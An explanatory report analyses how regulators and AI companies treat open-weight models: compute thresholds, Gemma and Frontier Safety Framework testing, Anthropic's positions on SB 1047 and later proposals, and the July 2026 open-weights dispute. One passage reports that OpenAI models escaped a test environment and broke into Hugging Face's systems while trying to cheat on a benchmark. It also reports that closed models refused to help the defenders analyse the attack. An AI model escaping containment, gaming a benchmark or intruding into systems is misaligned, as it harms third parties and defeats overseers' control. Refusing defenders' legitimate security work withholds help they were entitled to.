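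Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2 did. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, Kimi K3 scores close to leading closed models on popular benchmarks, but a British test found its hacking abilities far behind theirs. General benchmark scores can therefore also mislead about a particular danger. The Decoder suggests the gap could be a sign of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation takes far less compute than training from scratch, and a trigger that counts only the new model's training compute ignores the compute used to train the model it learned from.

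Parameter count is an even worse guide to capability than compute, and people often confuse the two. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page has a chart of open models' sizes against their ratings on Arena, a site where users vote on which of two answers they prefer. The largest Gemma 4 has 31 billion parameters and a rating of 1451. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters and a rating of 1455, so users would be expected to prefer each model about half the time. But Kimi K2.5 uses only about 32 billion parameters for each token, so the two models need similar compute per token of training. The chart is therefore good evidence against regulating by size, but weak evidence about compute.

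### Using compute to choose which models to test

People who defend compute triggers can accept most of these objections. They can use compute only to select models for testing, and base the release decision on the results. If the trigger flags a harmless model, the developer only has to run some unnecessary tests. NTIA took much the same view, and Google's phrase about supplementary assessments is compatible with it.

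This defence works only if the trigger covers the models that matter. A 10^26 trigger would have missed every open-weight model in the table, so their developers would have had no duty to test anything. Lowering it to 4 × 10^24 would cover all three, but the threshold would have to keep falling as training became more efficient, and more and more harmless models would be above it. It seems better to test a model if either its compute or its general benchmark scores are high. Small specialised models would still need a separate rule.

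Compute is also worth keeping as a supplement where good capability tests exist. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that automated tests are repeatable and broad, but poor at imitating the back-and-forth of real misuse. Every method also makes assumptions about the attacker. If testers assume too weak an attacker, a dangerous model can pass, and an open-weight release cannot be undone. Extra scrutiny for the largest models, even those with reassuring results, would offer some protection against this.

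### SB 1047

Google opposed SB 1047, as OpenAI and Meta did. The bill conflicted with two parts of Google's advice to NTIA. First, it used compute and cost to decide which models to cover, although its test for release, whether the risk was unreasonable, was closer to what Google wanted. Second, it made the original developer take reasonable care over some modified copies. Google had argued that responsibility should usually fall on whoever is closest to the end use, because the developer of an open model can't check what people do with it.

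### Gemma

Google published the first Gemma models in February 2024, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. Google's *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024) describes tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for hacking, and for autonomous replication, which is a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without help. The comment to NTIA adds that the testers used adversarial fine-tuning to measure how close the models came to a dangerous capability. They found nothing of concern, which is expected for models small enough to run on a laptop. Google ran these tests more than a year before OpenAI did the same for gpt-oss.

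The first Gemma licence let people use, change and share the models, including commercially, if they agreed to avoid harmful uses. Google told NTIA that open models would often still need terms of this kind. It dropped them with Gemma 4, which it published on April 2, 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announcement presents the change as a gain for developers, who no longer face "prescriptive terms of service". The loss to safety is probably small, since Google had said that a use policy does not stop malicious fine-tuning. But Google does give up a contractual claim against people it catches misusing the model.

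Its account of testing has also changed. In 2024 Google held Gemma to a stricter standard than its closed models. By July 2026, the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) promised "the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models". The tests may be at least as strict as before, because Gemini's tests have developed since 2024. But equal treatment is a weaker promise than the one Google made to NTIA, and the reason Google gave for that earlier promise still applies.

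Google released a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 for laptops in June (Lacombe and Martins, 2026, *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*), and total Gemma downloads passed one billion in August (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026, *Inside the Gemmaverse*). In December it released CellGemma, a version of Gemma 4 that predicts how cells respond to drugs (Razzaq, 2026, *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*). CellGemma shows that specialised biology models, for which Google thinks size is a misleading measure, can be built on a general open model.

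All of these appear to be well below 10^26 FLOP. To reach that level, the 31-billion-parameter model would need about 540 trillion training tokens, about 35 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B used. Google has offered its most capable models, the Gemini family, only through its own services, so it has never had to apply its API-first guideline to one of them.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's internal policy on dangerous models, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), relies on capability thresholds. Version 3.1, which appeared two weeks after Gemma 4, sets "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company takes precautions. One level covers models that give people with low to medium resources enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to cause such harm. Staff also set an earlier alert threshold for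 each level, to leave some margin between tests.

Google DeepMind's criteria don't include a compute figure. It defines a frontier model as one whose general abilities come near or exceed those of Google's other models. Staff consider size, along with benchmark results and other factors, when they decide whether a new version needs a full assessment, so Google DeepMind does make limited use of something like the filter described above. For models behind the frontier, which presumably include Gemma, it says only that it "may" run the preliminary check.

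If a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google DeepMind recommends guarding its weights against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. But it allows itself weaker security if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". So the company could, in principle, publish a model that had reached a critical level. The framework doesn't include the presumption against release that Google recommended in 2024.

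The model would still have to pass a separate review of the risk remaining after safeguards. Open-weight models should find it difficult to pass, since Google DeepMind acknowledges in the framework that releasing weights may let people remove any safeguard. However, reviewers may take into account what other companies' public models can already do. If a rival has released an equally dangerous model with fewer protections, Google DeepMind can conclude that its own release adds little risk. Wallace and colleagues warned against relying on this marginal-risk reasoning alone.

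Google DeepMind's own governance bodies make these decisions. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to share information with governments, but it doesn't give them a say in the release. The outside review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the new version as an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability.

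## Anthropic: the same mandatory tests for open and closed models

Anthropic sells access to its Claude models and, as of July 2026, had not released any open-weight models (Masnick, 2026, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*). In 2024 it asked California to let companies write their own safety plans and to hold them liable if a bad plan contributed to a catastrophe. By June 2026 it wanted outside evaluators to examine the most capable models and the government to have a way to block dangerous ones. Since October 2024 it has held that the same rules should apply whether or not a developer publishes the weights.

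### The July 2024 letter on SB 1047

On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the California Assembly's appropriations committee and offered to support SB 1047 if legislators amended it. The draft at the time required tests good enough to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. It also created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to write guidance. The state could seek large penalties from a developer with an inadequate plan even if nobody had been harmed.

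Anthropic agreed that companies had too little incentive to manage catastrophic risks, but thought nobody knew enough yet to write detailed rules. Its leaders had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what a model can do, but still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. A new agency that had never built a frontier model could easily require the wrong things.

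Under Anthropic's version, developers of covered models would have to publish a safety and security protocol but could decide what went into it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act against a developer only for failing to write, publish or follow a protocol, for making materially false statements about it, or for creating an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, the quality of the protocol would be a factor in determining whether the developer had taken reasonable care. If the protocol fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

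Anthropic kept the trigger of 10^26 FLOP and $100 million. It wanted California's Government Operations Agency to be able to raise these figures as people learned more about large models, but did not suggest letting the agency lower them. In hindsight, allowing only increases was the wrong direction, since several open-weight models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP now score far above GPT-4.

Anthropic also proposed counting a fine-tuned model as new once the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. For a model that cost $500 million, the threshold would be $50 million. A company that spent $40 million modifying that model would have none of a new developer's duties, so the original developer would be responsible for more of what others built on its weights. The final bill also used $10 million, but combined it with a compute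 threshold instead of a percentage.

### Liability for published weights

Anthropic did not discuss open weights in the letter, but its liability rule would have mattered to anyone who published them. It justified the rule by contrasting AI with a laptop. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts don't blame the manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent it. An AI developer can train its model to refuse, so Anthropic thought the developer had a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

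A developer that has published its weights is more like the laptop manufacturer in that it can't see misuse or cut off users. But it chose to give up that control, and it could have foreseen that users would fine-tune the refusals away. A court applying Anthropic's rule would probably ask whether the safety plan had dealt with this risk, for example by testing the model with adversarial fine-tuning, and whether other careful developers would have published the model. A developer that had run such tests and found little danger would have a reasonable defence, but one that had relied on refusals would struggle to defend itself.

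The developer would also face financial risk for as long as copies circulated. Anthropic's rule would have allowed open release but made publishing a powerful model financially riskier than selling access to it. The letter also proposed replacing court-ordered deletion of weights with "full securing", meaning destroying all but a few well-guarded copies. Nobody could carry out either order once the public had downloaded the weights.

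Liability is a weak deterrent against the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it has. A developer worth $10 billion loses everything whether its model contributes to $20 billion of damage or $200 billion, so it has too little reason to guard against the greater damage. Compulsory insurance might help if insurers priced it well. A developer based abroad might never pay.

### The August letter and the charge of weakening the bill

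The legislature made many of the changes Anthropic wanted. On August 21, the day OpenAI sent its letter opposing the bill, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, placed the new text about halfway between the original bill and Anthropic's version. He believed its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but said he was not certain, and he did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

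Amodei still worried that the Government Operations Agency could set binding requirements for auditors and that the Attorney General could seek an injunction before any harm occurred. He agreed with OpenAI that, in theory, the federal government might be best placed to handle national security risks. Unlike OpenAI, he doubted that Congress would act in time and didn't think California should wait.

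Critics objected that Anthropic had tried to remove the bill's main means of preventing a catastrophe, leaving the state mostly to punish companies afterwards. Amodei's own estimates gave the objection some support. He expected that serious misuse could be possible in as little as one to three years and that prescriptive rules might make sense in two to three, so the danger could arrive before the rules. Anthropic's exception for imminent risks would have helped only if somebody noticed the risk, and a company that chose its own tests might miss it.

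It is harder to say how much Anthropic weakened the final bill. Legislators dropped the Frontier Model Division and narrowed the penalties, but they kept injunctions, annual audits and the unreasonable-risk clause. In its defence, Anthropic argued that a narrower bill could win wider support. Newsom vetoed the bill anyway, objecting mainly to the trigger, which Anthropic had wanted to keep.

### The case for targeted regulation

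In October 2024, a month after the veto, Anthropic published *The case for targeted regulation*, which urged governments to act within eighteen months. It pointed to how fast models were improving. The best score it cited on SWE-bench, a test made of real software problems, had risen from 2 percent to 49 percent in a year.

Anthropic wanted companies to publish their safety policies and risk evaluations, and wanted a way to check that these were accurate. Since a company could publish a very weak policy, Anthropic also wanted the law to give companies a reason to write good ones. It was unsure how to do this, but one option it mentioned was for regulators to specify the standards a policy must meet. That was a change from July, when it had said the state should not prescribe what was in the plan. It also wanted any law to be simple and limited to the risks at issue, because burdensome rules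 could discredit the effort.

Under the post's proposal, companies would set capability thresholds in their own policies and say which safeguards each one triggers. The post does not recommend a compute figure, but Anthropic did argue for regulating the underlying model instead of particular uses. One reason was that training a model takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips and so is easier to track, which is also the practical argument for a compute trigger.

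Anthropic wanted regulation to "neither favor nor disfavor" open-weight models unless uniform tests showed that they were riskier or safer. If they had special risks, such as unrestricted fine-tuning, it wanted the law to encourage developers to address those risks.

The same rules can still produce different results for open and closed models. Under SB 1047's unreasonable-risk clause, a model could have passed as an API product but failed as an open release. Anthropic's position is neutral about the form of release only in the sense that the law doesn't decide in advance which forms are acceptable.

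### From 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP

Anthropic has since supported several criteria for which developers the rules should cover. In July 2025 it proposed transparency duties for frontier developers with $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research and capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. That September, Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 and called its 10^26 compute threshold "an acceptable starting point", but warned that the threshold might miss some powerful models. Anthropic wanted regulators to be able to update the rules.

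In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a framework, written mainly for the US federal government, with a compute threshold ten times lower. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic added that dangerous models might come to need less compute, in which case a capability threshold could make sense.

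The new duties would go beyond transparency by requiring developers to test for four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. Developers would also publish risk reports every six months and hire independent evaluators to review them. Anthropic set out ways for a government agency to fine developers, stop them from deploying further models or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, the agency might have to go to court before using these powers.

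In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained why the company had changed its mind. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so rules written then might have missed them. He thought the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview had since made the danger clear. He now compared AI models to aircraft, which regulators can ground if they fail safety tests.

Anthropic had also backed stronger state enforcement than OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that the two companies supported different versions of a Massachusetts bill. The version Anthropic supported required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue for penalties, while OpenAI's did neither.

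The June framework has no passage on open weights, but some of its rules would strongly affect open-weight releases. A developer would have to publish a new system card, a document describing a model's tests and abilities, if it released a covered model with much weaker safeguards than an earlier one of similar ability. Publishing a model's weights would often count as such a release. The agency could also act if a model posed a significant catastrophic risk "as deployed", taking account of its active safeguards. Safeguards that any user can remove should count for little in that assessment.

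The timing of the tests would be a problem, though, because the framework asks developers to engage outside evaluators regularly but doesn't clearly require an evaluator to finish before each release. For an open model, a warning a month after launch would be too late.

The compute threshold would also leave gaps. It would probably cover Kimi K3, if Moonshot AI also met the revenue or spending test, but not the earlier Kimi K2.5. Covering every sufficiently capable model would require the capability threshold that Anthropic left for later.

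### The July 2026 dispute

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. Its performance alarmed officials in Washington, and some suspected that Moonshot had distilled it from American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. The administration was also reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*).

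On July 24 a group led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Shepard (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the letter did not mention China or Moonshot. The signatories argued that open weights let more organisations build on advanced AI, increase competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They accepted that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace, but opposed "premature restrictions on open models". They also defended distillation as a common technique and wanted narrower legal remedies for its unlawful use.

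Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. By August 3 it had more than 270 signatories, but Anthropic was not among them. Anthropic also did not join the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched on July 27 to promote open models for cyber defence, according to The Next Web.

Amodei replied that day in a statement published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He most feared that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for military superiority or repression, and such a government could keep its best model secret. He also feared cyberattacks and biological attacks, and thought open models might pose a greater risk of these than closed ones.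 But he argued that banning American businesses from using open models would not help, because the attackers were unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

He proposed keeping advanced chips out of China, cracking down on large-scale distillation, and testing all sufficiently capable models before release for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He also thought new training methods might make open models safer, and wanted tests to measure how much risk remained.

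A mandatory test needs some consequence for failure. Under the kind of law Amodei supports, the government could block a dangerous model, which for an open-weight developer means a ban on publishing that model. Supporting such a law is compatible with opposing a ban on all open-weight models. Masnick's headline accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. That is unfair to a proposal that exempts less capable models, but the criticism is more justified for frontier models, where the freedom to modify a model is both a large part of its value and a reason it might fail the test.

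Enforcing the tests abroad is harder. If Moonshot publishes untested weights from China, an American law can do little except stop American companies from hosting or using the model, which, as Amodei had just explained, would not stop attackers. He acknowledged that testing would have to be global and include the Chinese government, and hoped that a shared interest in preventing AI-made biological weapons would make limited cooperation possible. Without such an agreement, mandatory tests would restrain American open-weight developers much more than Chinese ones.

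### Whether wide access favours defenders or attackers

The July letter argued that defenders need models about as good as those attackers use, so that they can detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Open models also let many independent teams look for flaws and develop safeguards.

An incident that month gave them a good example. During a test, OpenAI models escaped from their restricted environment and broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial closed models refused to help because of security concerns, so its staff used open models they could run themselves. One of them, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, reviewed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, The Next Web reports.

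The incident shows that a closed developer's models can cause harm too, and that defenders may need a model nobody else can switch off or restrict. But a closed developer could have solved the refusal problem by giving vetted security teams a less restricted version. The incident also provides little evidence about how much attackers gain from open models, because the attack came from models inside OpenAI.

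Amodei thought it at least as likely that wide access would favour attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines.

The two sides were partly talking about different dangers. A software company can fix a flaw and send the fix to millions of machines, whereas a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. Wide access could therefore help defenders in cybersecurity and attackers in biology. Even in cybersecurity, finding a flaw helps defenders only if someone fixes it before attackers use it. Anthropic's June framework recommended that the national cybersecurity agency prepare for 10 to 100 times as many reported flaws, and that operators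 of critical infrastructure face binding deadlines for installing fixes.

Amodei wanted rigorous testing before release to settle the question. Tests can show whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen or find a software flaw, but not whether attackers or defenders benefit more, which depends on how quickly hospitals, software companies and governments respond. A regulator would have to combine the test results with a judgement about those defences, and the answer could change after the weights were public.

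### The charge of self-interest

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Critics call this regulatory capture, where established companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei conceded that a ban on open-weight AI would protect American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal".

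His opposition to the ban counts in his favour, because the ban was the measure most likely to remove cheap Chinese competitors from Anthropic's home market. The tests he wants would also apply to Anthropic, but a closed developer would probably find them easier to pass, and a crackdown on distillation would directly protect the models Anthropic sells. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) finds Anthropic's cyber concerns credible, but warns that restricted access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers.

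The companies on the other side also have commercial interests. Forlini points out that Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models, and that companies like Replit, which build products on other developers' models, gain from cheaper ones. Everyone's position roughly matches how they make money, so motives are a poor guide to who is right.

### What followed

Unlike the tests Anthropic proposes, the White House's review of AI models is voluntary and leaves out American open-weight models. The White House met leading companies about the plan on August 4, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that the review covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, and that open models might face it later if they made a breakthrough. The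 White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) explains that by mid-October the US government had still not imposed a general ban on Chinese models or put their developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over distillation. Anthropic had meanwhile added its own defences against distillation, including limiting users' edits to earlier parts of a conversation, which makes the model's reasoning harder to extract.

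In November the administration was considering a milder measure that would require American companies to disclose publicly when they use Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Officials hoped to discourage their use without restrictions that might anger Beijing or American industry.
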